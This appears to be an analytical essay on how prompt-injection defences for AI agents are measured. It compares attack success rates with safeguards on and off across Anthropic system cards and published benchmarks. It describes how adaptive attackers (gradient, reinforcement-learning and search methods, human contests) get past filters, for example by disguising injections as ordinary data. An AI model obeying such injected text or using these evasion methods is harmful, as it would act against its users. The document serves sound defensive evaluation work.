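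The zero in coding would probably not have lasted either. By the time of Opus 4.8, Shade could find no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against older models, including Opus 4.6. With 200 attempts per scenario, this version succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios with thinking and 38 without. Against Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded in none with thinking and one without. This result is better evidence of resistance than the earlier zero, but Gray Swan had not trained the attacker against Mythos Preview itself.

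Browser tests showed the same pattern. Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 with thinking in 2.06% of 389 scenarios, while the professional red-teamers' attacks described earlier succeeded in 119 of 148. The environments differed, and the red-teamers had developed their attacks against that model, but the automated attacks had clearly missed many vulnerabilities.

Comparisons between settings are fairer when the same people attack all of them. In a one-week contest that Anthropic and Gray Swan ran for Sonnet 5, red-teamers attacked several models without knowing which was which. No attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in tool use, but 0.41% did in coding, so a tester who tried only tool use would have reported a success rate of zero. Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.35% in tool use and 0.1% in coding. These rankings are fragile because each setting had only three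 or four scenarios.

### Zeros that are not resistance

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to resist it, such as the model never reading the injection. For example, an agent can book a hotel without opening the page that contains the attack. If it opens that page in 10 of 100 runs and obeys the injection once, the attack succeeds in 1% of all runs but in 10% of the runs in which the agent opened the page.

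Anthropic's browser tests for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 counted only the injections the model had viewed. Its later cards use environments selected so that the model always views the injections. Other testers can search the log of the model's context for the injected text and publish the number of exposures. They need that number for both the defended and undefended runs, because a defence that makes the agent give up early will also reduce exposures.

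The model may also have obeyed the injection and then failed at the task. An injection cannot make an agent steal money through a bank's transfer form if the agent cannot fill in the form, but that protection ends once a successor can. Three of the models in the Arena could not process images, and the organisers left them out of the computer-use scenarios, where their failures would have looked like robustness. To check for this, a tester can remove the injection and give the model the attacker's task as an ordinary request from the user. Many of the Arena's harmful actions, such as marking an email as read when it contains an important deadline, suit this check because they are unremarkable in themselves. If the model cannot do the task when its own user asks, the scenario should not count as evidence of resistance.

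The scoring can be wrong too. Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in ART, which changed some scores that Anthropic had already published. Even a correct score may measure something narrower than the reader assumes. In the Arena, 23.7% of the harmful actions that Opus 4.5 carried out also passed the judge that checked for concealment and similar criteria. The model therefore seems to have done what the attacker wanted about four times as often as its 0.5% score suggests. A user can still lose money to a harmful action that the agent discloses afterwards. Reporting the two judgements separately, as Dziemian and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

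Checking a scorer takes little work. The tester can write a script that performs the attacker's action and confirm that the scorer records a success, then run the agent with no attack and confirm that the scorer records none. Reading a sample of the attacks scored as failures will catch errors that the script does not.

Scoring errors can also raise the baseline, the attack success rate without a defence. Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, adds attacker-controlled tools to the agent's selection even when the agent has not chosen them, and counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own tools, with the attacker's tools still available, the baseline fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Most of the 73.58 points by which a defence could have lowered the original rate therefore came from the benchmark adding the tools itself.

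### Good filters or easy tests?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found these faults while testing a very simple defence called the Sanitizer. A language model reads each tool's output alongside the user's request and removes suspicious instructions before passing the output on. They wrote one prompt for it and did not tune it for any benchmark. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success fell from 57.7% to zero on AgentDojo, from 56.1% to zero on a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent's basic attacks. On the uncorrected Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks still counted as successes, partly because that benchmark penalises the use of harmless tools.

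GPT-4o was vulnerable to most of these attacks, so the filter did add protection. But other defences had also reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero or close to it. CaMeL's rate was 0.00%, and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, had a published rate of 0.47%. When several defences stop nearly every attack, the floor effect appears in the results with defences on, and the benchmark can no longer rank the defences.

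To test whether the filter was strong or the attacks were weak, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked in three stages on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. They used the benchmark's existing attacks, then seven templates that disguise an injection as trustworthy information, and finally a language model that had information about the defence and revised its attacks over ten rounds. The existing attacks never got past the Sanitizer, but the three stages together succeeded 30.0% of the time against it and 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor. The Sanitizer was much the better defence, although the two had published scores less than half a percentage point apart.

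## What do developers' tests with safeguards on and off show?

A developer can switch its own safeguards off and repeat an attack, which outside testers can rarely do. Anthropic published three such comparisons in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, covering coding, computer use and browsing. Each gives results for several models, so readers can also check whether a safeguard helps some models more than others.

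In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguard is a set of probes, small detectors that inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test uses auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous action after the model proposes it.

The attackers differ too. For coding, Anthropic used the version of Shade described earlier, which Gray Swan had trained against older Claude models on the same 40 scenarios. For computer use, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the 14 test scenarios. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario for both coding and computer use. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments.

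The attacker had as many attempts with the safeguards on as with them off. However, Anthropic doesn't describe retraining the attacker against the safeguards in any of the three tests, so the comparisons aren't fully matched. The tests probably overstate how much the safeguards help, because an attacker who had practised against the probes might have learned what gets past them. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the exact target and risk detection with every attempt. That is a good reason to expect lower success rates in practice, whether the safeguards are on or off.

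### The same probes on four models

These are the coding results with extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, probes off | Probes on | Relative reduction | Scenarios lost, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% | 23 / 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% | 13 / 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 71% | 7 / 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% | 8 / 11 of 40 |

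The probes removed about 70% of the successful attempts on Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even though the highest baseline was more than 20 times the lowest. The defence value shrank with the baseline, from 4.94 percentage points on Opus 4.8 to 0.22 on Sonnet 5. If the relative reduction were always this stable, testers could measure it on a weaker model, where more attempts succeed, and assume it holds for a stronger one. With the probes off, about 560 attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 and only 25 on Sonnet 5.

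Mythos 5 does not fit the pattern. Its percentages correspond to 36 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts without the probes and 33 with them, but attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with the probes on, compared with eight without. This increase is not evidence that the probes did harm, because even if the 11 scenarios included all eight, the paired exact test would give a p-value of 0.25.

The table suggests, but doesn't establish, that the probes helped Mythos 5 less than Opus 5. The reduction on Mythos 5 was small, while successful attacks on Opus 5 fell from 45 to 14. If all the attempts were independent, the difference between the two models' relative reductions would have a p-value of about 0.006. But successes tend to cluster within scenarios, and if that doubled the variance, the p-value would rise to about 0.05.

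The same safeguard could plausibly produce a smaller relative reduction on a more resistant model. For a fixed set of attacks, the relative reduction is roughly the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguard stops. Suppose that 70 of 100 attacks are blatant and 30 are subtle, and that a probe catches 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On a model that obeys all 100, the probe stops 66, a reduction of 66%. If a more resistant model ignores the blatant attacks without the probe but still obeys the subtle ones, the probe stops only three of the remaining 30, a reduction of 10%.

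Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a warning to a suspicious tool result but still passes it to the model, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the probes in the coding test worked the same way, their effect would also depend partly on how well each model responds to the warning.

### One scenario out of fourteen

In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of the 14 scenarios in every configuration. In the run with thinking, successful attempts fell from 15 (0.54%) without the probes to 7 (0.25%) with them. In the run labelled "without thinking", they rose from 11 (0.39%) to 12 (0.43%). Anthropic describes this rise of one success in 2,800 attempts as indistinguishable from noise. The fall from 15 to 7 is not much better evidence of an effect, since all of those successes came from a single scenario.

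A later correction makes the two July runs on Opus 5 more useful for judging how much results vary by chance. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Gray Swan had mislabelled some runs. A change in default settings had left thinking on for the Claude 5 models in tests labelled "without thinking". Both July runs therefore used thinking and were nearly repeats of each other, yet one suggested that the probes halved the attack success rate and the other suggested no benefit.

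Sonnet 5 varied even more. Its two July baselines were 2.25% and 6.04%, a gap of 3.8 points. The probes lowered the rate by less than that, 0.8 points in one run and 2.2 in the other. The thinking settings may not have been identical, so the gap between baselines may not be entirely due to chance. When Gray Swan reran Opus 5 with thinking actually off, the model's baseline was 3.57%, about nine times the mislabelled figure, and the probes lowered it only to 3.29%.

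Opus 4.8 is the most useful model in this test, because its labels were correct and attacks succeeded against it often. The probes reduced its attack success rate by 28% with thinking on (from 7.14% to 5.11%) and by 40% with thinking off (from 6.21% to 3.75%), compared with 70% and 76% in coding. The probes may be worse at detecting instructions in screenshots, or the attacks may have been better because Shade had optimised them directly on the test scenarios. When an attacker had 200 attempts, the probes made no visible difference. With thinking on, attacks succeeded in seven scenarios without the probes and eight with them. With thinking off, they succeeded in nine scenarios in both cases.

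With so few scenarios, even a large change can be inconclusive. For Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. The measured defence value is more than 21 points, but a net change of three scenarios cannot give a p-value below 0.25 in the paired test.

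### A zero that is informative

The browser test recorded zeros for three of the four models with auto mode on:

| Model, with thinking | Environments lost, safeguards off | Auto mode on | Measured reduction | Reduction supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 99% | at least 94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 | 100% | at least 96% |
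| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 | 100% | at least 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 | 100% | at least 60% |

Only 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded without safeguards, but those successes were spread over nine environments. With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded, so all nine environments improved, and the paired test gives a p-value of 0.004. Because the total with auto mode on is zero, readers can run this test without the results for each environment, which is not usually possible from totals alone.

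The last column of the table is an approximate calculation from the published counts. If auto mode multiplies the attacks' success rate by r, each lost environment has a probability of 1/(1 + r) of being in the undefended arm, and the probability that all nine are there is (1/(1 + r))⁹. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.40, so the nine environments support a reduction of at least 60%. Mythos 5 also has a measured reduction of 100%, but its 71 environments support a much stronger conclusion.

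Anthropic repeated the browser test in September with 110 environments, using attacks that red-teamers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in two environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode (p = 0.5). Two successes were too few to show whether auto mode helped, so the result does not necessarily mean the safeguard had become worse. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so the evidence for that model remained strong (p = 0.002).

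The two browser tests don't measure how much auto mode adds to the product customers already have. The baseline in both was Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, with its probes switched off. In the real product the probes always run, so a customer who turns on auto mode gains only the action classifier. Measuring what the classifier adds would require an arm with only the probes, which neither test has. Anthropic describes the two layers as failing independently, because the probes check incoming text and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Testing that claim would take four arms: neither layer, only the probes, only the classifier, and both.

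### Separating old safeguards from new ones

An earlier browser test did have an intermediate arm. In November 2025, Anthropic compared the bare model with two versions of its Chrome extension's safeguards, the original preview version and an improved one. Both used classifiers to flag suspicious content and then adjusted the model's behaviour. An automated attacker combined techniques Anthropic knew to be effective and had 100 attempts in each environment.

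| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | New safeguards | Reduction, old / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 22% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 22% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 8% / 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5% / 83% |

The old safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate by only 0.4 points. Each arm had about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the standard error of that difference would be about 0.7 points even if the attempts were independent. The preview's safeguards may have added nothing on this model, and there would be no way to tell without the model-only arm.

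All four baselines were far enough from zero to show the new safeguards' effect clearly, and the relative reduction was between 80% and 86% on each. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's tests that a relative reduction can carry over from one model to another. However, the models were similarly robust, with baselines that differed by less than a factor of two. Anthropic also counted only the attacks that each model encountered, so the arms may have faced somewhat different mixtures of attacks.

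### What a stronger attacker changes

By September 2026, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade for coding, for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 scenarios. Its success rates were far from zero. These are the results with thinking that Anthropic published:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, probes off | Probes on | Relative reduction | Scenarios lost, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
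| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% | 40 / 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% | 40 / 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% | 36 / 35 of 40 |

The probes had a defence value of 72.7 points on Opus 5 and 3.7 on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 looked far safer than Opus 5 with the probes off, but the two were within three points of each other with the probes on. With thinking off, the probes helped Sonnet 5 even less, lowering its rate from 40.30% to 37.51%.

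In tests with the earlier version of Shade, the probes appeared to remove about 70% of successful attacks on both models. For Sonnet 5, that estimate was based on only 25 successful attacks and did not hold against the stronger attacker. Most of the attacks that now beat Sonnet 5 may also get past the probes, like the subtle attacks in the example above. Sonnet 5 may also respond less well to the probes' warnings, and the published totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart. In either case, applying the reduction measured on Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 would have greatly overstated the probes' effect.

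This test also has a ceiling effect. Opus 5 lost all 40 scenarios both with the probes off and with them on, so the count of lost scenarios doesn't show the probes' benefit. The probes cut the success rate of a single attempt from 91% to 18%, which is a large benefit if someone is likely to notice repeated attempts. Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test and not a model of what it expects from real attackers, but it plans to make this test its main coding benchmark.

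### Which model answered?

In September, Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, which complicates these comparisons. The classifiers screen for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a request triggers the hacking classifier, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of the model under test.

With the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses in the test of Fable 5.1 and 57% in the test of Opus 5, but none in the test of Sonnet 5. Opus 5's baseline rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68%, and it lost 27 scenarios instead of 13. Sonnet 5's results with thinking barely changed, so the rise for Opus 5 probably came from the weaker Opus 4.8's replies. If so, a safeguard against misuse by users made the system more vulnerable to injections from third parties. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers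 interact.

Fable 5.1's results are even harder to interpret. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts overall, but every success came from a response by the fallback model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because it answered only requests that the classifier had let through, and those may have contained easier attacks. A fair baseline for Fable 5.1 would need the same attacks with the fallback off.

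The fallback does not always reduce robustness. On the latest version of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the fallback model handled (0.06%) and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled (0.07%). In the browser test, however, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through fallback responses.

### Zero successes with auto mode

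In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. It supported the decision partly with a test it had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

But attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three had 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160. Auto mode could therefore lower the average success rate by at most 0.09 percentage points in this test, however good it was. The testers had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, which is older than the three models tested.

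The same test covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. Anthropic's headline comparison sets its own 0.00% against OpenAI's 5.83%, which is fair for whole systems facing these attacks. The results for the safeguards themselves favour OpenAI, because Auto-review had a defence value of 13.2 points and removed 69% of the successful attacks, whereas the test provides almost no evidence that auto mode removed any.

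The comparison has other limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser integration, so the test did not include the safeguards built into each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic has better evidence for auto mode from tests that did not depend on fooling the model first. In one, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions during a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced a real one. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened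 it. These results show that the classifier recognises many dangerous actions, but they do not measure how often an injection would cause one.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that succeeded against Opus 5 in Claude Code with auto mode on. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. For three successes in five, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%.

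Rehberger's success rates of 60% to 80% are compatible with Trajectory Labs' rate of 0.00% because the two tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a set of attacks built for an older model would work across 72 scenarios. Rehberger showed that at least one attack works on the defended product, and repeated runs of that attack measure how reliably it works, not how common such attacks are. Finding no successes in 72 scenarios is also consistent with a scenario-level success rate of about 4% in the population that Trajectory Labs sampled.

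Rehberger's attack may not belong to that population. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, first discussed it as a prompt injection but later agreed with a reader that it was not a classic one, since the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A test of only injected instructions would therefore have missed it, however many attempts it included. In a few of Rehberger's runs, auto mode also blocked Claude's attempt to stop the harmful program after Claude had detected it. All of Rehberger's counts come from runs with auto mode on, so they give a defended rate but not a defence value. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

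### Figures for other developers

Gray Swan's benchmark offers a wider comparison, but it doesn't compare results with safeguards on and off. Its latest version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. Opus 5 had scored 2.0% on the earlier version, so its higher rate reflects changes in the test, including new attacks and the fallback.

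The testers switched off Anthropic's injection-specific safeguards but reached the other companies' models through their public services. Anthropic acknowledges that those services may have had safeguards of their own. The 9.2% for Gemini could therefore be a defended rate, in which case the bare model is more vulnerable than it looks. It could also be a baseline, in which case a Google product with added safeguards could be considerably safer. For OpenAI, the Codex figures do separate the baseline from the defended rate, but they cover only one product and come from a test that a competitor paid for.

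Anthropic's figures also become outdated quickly. Later in September it released Claude Opus 5.5, which it reports did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two more models, released in November, as upgrades to Fable and Mythos. The probes had very different effects on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so the September reductions may not apply to any of these newer models. Outside testers will find it harder to check whether they do, because Anthropic's new rule lets them switch off the probes but not the blocking classifiers.

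## Have published defences been tested against too weak a threat?

Anthropic's probes looked much less useful on Sonnet 5 once Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker. Researchers in image recognition met the same problem years earlier with attacks that alter a picture slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Many papers reported defences that held up against fixed attacks, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that such defences broke once the attacker adapted to them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already passed adaptive tests. Ma and colleagues cite both studies as reasons to distrust a score against a single fixed attack. The 2020 study is also a reason for caution when designers choose their own adaptive attack, since an adaptive attack can still be weak.

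Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests in image research were a decade ago. Many designers reuse lists of old attack prompts. Others run a general-purpose optimising attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to the defence. Strong attacks are also harder to find than they were for images, where simple algorithms that need little compute find weaknesses more reliably than people do. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and expert humans routinely outperform them.

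### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their designers' own tests. They used four methods. The first follows the target model's gradients, which indicate how a change of wording would alter the output. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success. The third is a search in which one language model rewrites the most promising attempts and another grades the results. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

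The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Reinforcement learning had a success rate of 100% against Circuit Breakers, a way of training models to resist jailbreaks, and 98% against RPO, a protective prompt found by optimisation. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, whose designers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had been wrongly scored as a success.

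Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rely only on the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without prompt defences.

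However, the 1% is due more to the model than to the defence. It comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time with no added defence.

### What the twelve results leave out

A defence may still help when attacks succeed more than 90% of the time, because they might succeed even more often without it. Nasr and colleagues' headline comparison can't measure that difference, since it compares the designers' earlier results with new ones and the defence was on in both. They respond that they did not set out to compare defences or evaluate them fully. They claim that current tests give misleading results, and the rise in attack success from near zero supports this whatever the undefended rate was.

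For the defences tested on AgentDojo, they also ran the search against undefended models. These are the success rates for the fixed attack and the search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed / search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed / search | Llama 3.3 70B: fixed / search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 28% / 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 25% / 100% |
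| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 99% |
| ProtectAI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 31% / 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 33% / 82% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 23% / 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 1% / 61% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it showed no difference between the filters. Under the search, PromptGuard's defence value on that model was zero and PIGuard's was 26 percentage points.

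Spotlighting did slightly better still on GPT-5 Mini, with a defence value of 28 points. This conflicts with the paper's statement that prompt defences add no robustness. The statement fits Gemini and Llama, where Spotlighting gained one point. But on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in about 60 of 80 cases without Spotlighting and 38 with it. If the cases are independent, the difference has a p-value below 0.001.

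Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too. If so, Spotlighting would add little against an attacker with that budget, but it would still add 28 points against one with the smaller budget.

The attack success rate against undefended Gemini and Llama was already 100%. A defence can slow an attacker down without preventing eventual success. The median successful search took 13 queries against undefended Gemini and 46 with PIGuard on. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the delay.

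The contest also had matched challenges, in which participants attacked the same scenario with and without a defence, not knowing whether one was present. Oddly, the success rate of submissions was higher with the defence in 17 of 30 comparisons and lower in only 10. PromptGuard appeared to raise the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%.

A filter can make a model easier to attack, as ProtectAI may have done on Haiku, but it seems unlikely that so many did. MELON was the exception, with lower attack success rates on five of six models, including a fall from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking. Participants chose how often to try each challenge and could reuse what they had learned in another. Many beginners, or one person submitting spam, would also lower the rate for whichever challenge they chose.

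The contest is much better evidence than the search that weaknesses exist. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that it and the participants both attacked, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

### Adaptive attacks with the defence on and off

AutoDojo's attacker has fewer resources. It sees only how many times each injection succeeded, not which defence is running. A language model reads the best attempts so far, suggests why the others failed and writes one new injection. It repeats this six times for each target. The injection must work for several user requests, because a real attacker who plants text in a hotel review does not know who will read it.

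Ma and colleagues ran this attacker against five models, each with no defence and with ten different defences. On undefended GPT-4o-mini it succeeded 52.4% of the time, which is less than the 58.6% of the fixed attack. They had required AutoDojo to return a newly written injection even when an old one worked better. As they point out in an appendix, a real attacker would simply use the old one, so the rate available to that attacker is at least the better of the two for each target. A fair estimate of defence value should therefore take the higher rate in each arm. In this table, the last column does so:

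| Defence on GPT-4o-mini | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Defence value, fixed attack | Defence value, higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | | |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 46.0 | 25.2 |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 58.6 | 30.6 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 51.4 | 43.2 |
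| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.6 | 58.6 |

PIGuard still removed about half of the risk under the adaptive attack, although the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. The fixed attack had therefore overstated its value by almost a factor of two. The adaptive attack also changed the ranking. PIGuard tied with CaMeL for first place against the fixed attack, but against the stronger of the two attacks it fell behind ProtectAI and all four defences that limit the agent's actions.

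The filters failed because they look for text that reads like an instruction, and the adaptive injections read like ordinary data. These injections worked best when the user had left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list. With PIGuard on, 54.2% of attacks succeeded in those cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the whole task. Only 24 of the 389 cases left the choice to a document, so the exact gap is uncertain.

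Progent, CaMeL and ROPE largely resisted the attacks. Progent allows only the tool calls permitted by a policy derived from the user's request, and ROPE blocks a sensitive call if a key value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from untrusted text. Rewording an injection does not change where its values came from. However, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT against a cheaper auxiliary model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real configuration might do better.

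None of the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested limits actions in this way. They skipped CaMeL and similar systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, where the agent settles its plan before reading the untrusted text. Their results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model or filter recognising or resisting malicious text.

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 560 cases covering shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Under the adaptive attack, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.6% to 14.8% with PIGuard and from 21.4% to 36.6% with DataFilter. The rate without a defence was 59.1%, so both filters again kept much of their benefit.

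On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack raised the success rate against DRIFT from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the undefended rate also rose, to 1.8%. These rates represent six successful attacks with DRIFT and seven without it, too few to show whether DRIFT adds any protection on Haiku.

### Three further tests from 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares seven defences on Qwen3-4B, testing each against five fixed attacks and six adaptive attacks. The most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack.

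The two averages come from different cases, though. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. The highest attack success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% with the fixed attacks to 57.5% with the adaptive ones. Subtracting the averages from these baselines gives a mean defence value of 24.5 points against the fixed attacks and 15.7 against the adaptive ones. The mean value therefore fell by about 9 points, less than half the 20-point increase in average attack success.

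Individual defences varied widely around that average. PIGuard's value fell from 40.5 points to 7.5, or three cases out of 40, while Prompt Sandwiching's rose from 20.7 to 30.0. The paper also introduces a defence, RETA, which trains a model to check its actions against the user's request. The best adaptive attack on RETA succeeded 7.5% of the time on the same model. This is promising, but RETA's designers ran the attacks themselves, as did the designers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

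Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. The injections tried to insert things like phishing links or false error messages into the answers. The adaptive attacker rewrites an injection in ten styles. If none works, it makes the text subtler when the defence has detected it and more forceful when the model has ignored it. The main tests used Qwen3-4B, and these are the average success rates:

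| Defence | Better of two fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Defence value, fixed | Defence value, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | | |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 14 | 7 |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 92% | 42 | 7 |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 86% | 61 | 13 |
| PIGuard | 27% | 79% | 45 | 20 |
| DataFilter | 37% | 58% | 35 | 41 |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 45% | 46 | 54 |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 65 | 78 |
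| AttentionTracker | 0% | 1% | 72 | 98 |

Attack success rose against every defence, yet four of the eight defence values went up. SecAlign++ let through three times as many attacks as before, but its value increased by 13 points because the success rate without a defence rose even more. Reporting only the rates with defences on would have made this look like a failure. AttentionTracker's near-perfect score is less useful than it looks because the system completed only 15% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

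SecAlign++ is another name for MetaSecAlign, the trained defence that Nasr and colleagues attacked with their search. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 100% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding model without that training, so the training lowered the success rate by only 4 points. The tasks and models differed from those in Geng and colleagues' test, but the attackers probably account for much of the gap between 4 points and the 78 measured there. Geng and colleagues' attacker used a model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite its injections, while Nasr and colleagues' used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A defence's measured value against one adaptive attack can still overstate what it would add against a better one.

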